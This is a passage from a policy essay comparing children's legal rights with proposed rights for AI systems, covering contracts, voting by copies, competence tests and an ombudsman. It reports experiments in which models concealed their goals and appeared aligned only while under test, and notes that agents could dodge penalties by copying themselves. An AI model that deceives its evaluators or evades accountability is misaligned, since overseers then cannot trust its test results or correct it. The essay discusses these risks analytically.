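Lawmakers also mostly granted children the rights that carried little risk or that adults could override, so the good results may reflect this caution rather than show that partial rights are generally safe. For AI systems, protection from pointless cruelty would be a similarly cautious choice, unlike an unlimited right to own property.

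Legislators can also fairly easily take back a right they regret giving children, as several US states have done with minors' power to consent to treatment. It might be much harder to take property rights back from an AI system that had already used them to acquire money and computing power.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal also conflicts with the idea of a trial. Legislators can run a trial safely because they can end it, but contract rights prevent conflict only if an AI system can expect them to last. Salib and Goldstein think trade itself would protect the rights, since people who abolished them would lose its benefits. That may be true once trade is valuable, but if legislators announced that the rights were temporary, a system would have less reason to cooperate from the start.

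Hoel and Aguirre object that almost any right for AI would start a slide toward a "rights monster" that leaves humans without power. They point out that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone, which would in practice give the agent many of a corporation's rights. The children's record gives little support to the idea that one right generally leads to others, because minors who gained one right often waited decades for the next or never got it. But an AI system with money could pay for lobbying to gain more rights, while a girl's right to consent to contraception does not help her obtain a vote. The slide is therefore a serious risk for property and contract rights and a much smaller one for a rule against cruelty.

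### Moral status and growing up

Even Hafen, who wanted to keep most decisions from children, defended restrictions as good for them. Nobody can yet say whether anything is good or bad for an AI system. Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would develop any inner experience within ten years. AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness, so the figure is better evidence of disagreement than of the true probability.

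Hoel and Aguirre think the design of current artificial neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even a conscious system might lack the single, lasting point of view that personhood requires. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that equating AI with oppressed humans could trivialize the achievement of human rights. It concludes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality but none has to, and that all should refrain for now.

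Supporters can reply that uncertainty is a reason for modest precautions. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that the law protects animals from some suffering without treating them as persons. It also cites the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who argue that people who create human-like AI would have ethical obligations to it. Such obligations would make a developer's position a little more like a parent's. But like the caretaker thesis about children, a duty of care supports protecting the system more clearly than letting it make decisions.

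Children also grow into adults, and lawmakers know what adults are like. A 15-year-old who gains the vote early receives a right she would have had at 18 anyway, and one who is wrongly refused has only a few years to wait. An AI system has no age at which it would automatically gain full standing. Opponents can argue that this makes every grant riskier, because a system's successor may be far more capable and nobody knows what full standing would lead to. Supporters can answer that it also makes a mistaken refusal worse, because the refusal would never expire. Both points are sound, and together they favor laws that legislators must review over laws meant to be permanent.

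### Counting voters who can be copied

Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself to do the work, raising the legal question of whether there is one agent or eighteen.

A court could usually postpone that decision until something went wrong, but an election official could not. Suppose 10,000 people in a town vote, 5,200 for candidate A and 4,800 for candidate B, and every AI agent also has a vote. One agent favors B. It makes seventeen copies that share its preference, and each of the eighteen then does the same. After *n* rounds of copying there are 18ⁿ agents, all voting for B.

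| Rounds of copying | AI agents | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,200 | 4,801 |
| 1 | 18 | 5,200 | 4,818 |
| 2 | 324 | 5,200 | 5,124 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 5,200 | 10,632 |

By the third round, B has more than twice as many votes as A, although no human voter has changed sides. The copying might take minutes, depending on the available computers, whereas parents who wanted to add 16-year-olds to an electorate would need sixteen years.

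Other counting rules do not solve the problem. If copies of a system split one vote equally, making more copies would not increase their combined weight, but a developer could alter each copy slightly and claim that they were different systems. Copies that had worked separately for years might also have good reasons to vote differently. One vote per model would reward companies for releasing more models, and one vote per owner would give owners a second vote. If the government set a quota for AI voters, officials would decide how much influence AI systems had in choosing the government.

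These difficulties would remain even if everyone agreed that AI systems were conscious and wise. They affect only rights that depend on counting individuals, so a rule against cruelty would work the same way whether it protected one copy of a system or a million.

Contracts are somewhere in between. Leibo and colleagues warn that an AI agent could escape a penalty by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as a dishonest business closes and reopens under another name. They suggest requiring registration and a deposit to cover damages, modeled on the fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave's business dealings. A deposit limits the problem because each new copy would need its own deposit before it could trade.

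### Who benefits from a system's status

Adults have sometimes gained from children's rights, and many of the lawsuits over minors' consent protected doctors. But an AI developer has far more control over what a system says about politics or the system's own interests than parents have over their children's opinions. If AI systems could vote or sue, a company could produce large numbers of voters or plaintiffs whose views suited it.

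A company could also use its product's status to avoid blame. Rost reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI." Critics suspect that some talk of AI consciousness serves to deflect regulation. This risk is a strong reason to keep a human or company liable whatever status the system has.

Companies also have an interest in denying that their systems have interests, because a system without rights is property that its owner can sell, retrain or delete without asking anyone. A developer's denial therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim that its model does have interests. In either case, the evidence would need to come from someone who does not profit from the answer.

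### Testing a system that may recognize the test

A competence test relies on answers that reflect how someone will decide when it matters. Teenagers, like AI systems, can mislead an assessor, as Cassandra C. did when she falsely promised to have chemotherapy. But a doctor can usually talk to people who have known the patient for years. Many AI systems have no comparable history, and an update can change a system's behavior soon after the system passes the test.

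Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models concealed their goals during safety evaluations and appeared to share human aims only while under test. A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose half of all systems are competent to make some decision and 90 percent of those pass a test, while only 10 percent of the others do. A system that passes then has a 90 percent chance of being competent:

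0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

Now suppose that recognizing the test lets 60 percent of the incompetent systems pass. The chance that a system with a passing score is competent falls to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

The figures are invented, but in general a pass becomes weaker evidence of suitability as unsuitable systems get better at recognizing what an examiner wants and supplying it. Examiners could disguise the test or study the system's internal workings, but Alexander and Simon describe the science of interpreting those workings as still in its infancy.

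### What each legal form would need

An AI version of an **age line** would need some fixed feature to stand in for maturity. Time since release is a poor candidate, because a model's judgment does not improve just because time passes. A capability threshold would be more informative, but the most capable systems could also do the most harm with legal powers. An automatic grant of those powers would also extend to every copy of a model, so an age line would lose the simplicity that makes it attractive as a rule for 16-year-olds.

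The existing state bans work like an age limit that no one can ever reach. Rost objects that they have no end date and no procedure for scientific review. He suggests that Oklahoma could have limited its ban to ten years, after which legislators would have to renew it, or required a review if a body such as the National Academies reported a major change in the science. Either change would keep the ban in place for now. Legislators whose main concern is liability would lose nothing by agreeing to a review, though those who believe on religious grounds that only humans can be persons will see no need for one.

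A **competence test** would need to cover one type of decision at a time, as the Gillick test does. An assessor independent of the developer would have to repeat it after each significant update, and someone would have to establish which copies of the system it applied to. Alexander and Simon suggest criteria for full personhood that include reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity, consciousness and the ability to keep promises, but they concede that researchers still need to find measurable signs of these. Until such signs are found, a test would mainly give power to whoever designed it.

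For contracts, the law could require an AI system to have enough money behind it to pay for its mistakes, instead of testing its competence. An A-corp with a known human owner and a compulsory deposit would come close to meeting this requirement. This form of limited standing is workable, but it comes from company law and has almost no basis in the law on children.

An **ombudsman** would require settling fewer questions than medical consent or voting, because the office could investigate how developers treat their systems without deciding whether those systems are conscious, how many there are or whether they can make decisions. It would need to be independent of AI companies and have the legal power to obtain their records. England's children's commissioner used a similar power to discover how often police strip-searched children. The office should choose its own investigations, because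 one system and its copies could file a million complaints overnight, and a developer could train a system to complain or to stay silent. Humans would keep every decision and remain liable for every injury, which respects Leo XIV's concern about responsibility. The arrangement would not prevent anyone from switching off a system.

As written, Utah's law would probably allow such an office, since studying how companies treat AI systems does not require the state to recognize them as persons. Missouri's proposed law would be a bigger obstacle because it would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. Rost points to a British precedent, a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. Such a committee is a closer model than Norway's ombudsman because nobody knows whether an AI system loses anything when its owner retrains it or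 leaves it idle for a year, while the ombudsman knew from the beginning that children need safety, schooling and someone to look after them.

Opponents can fairly ask why taxpayers should fund an office for systems that may have no interests. They may also fear that the office would encourage people to believe that chatbots suffer. A small committee with a fixed budget and an end date would limit the cost, and it would be as free to report no evidence of suffering as to recommend protection. Of the three forms, this one best suits the differences between software and children, mainly because it grants so little. It would disappoint anyone who thinks an AI system should be able to refuse work or own property, just as an ombudsman who could not help a child leave home would have disappointed Holt.
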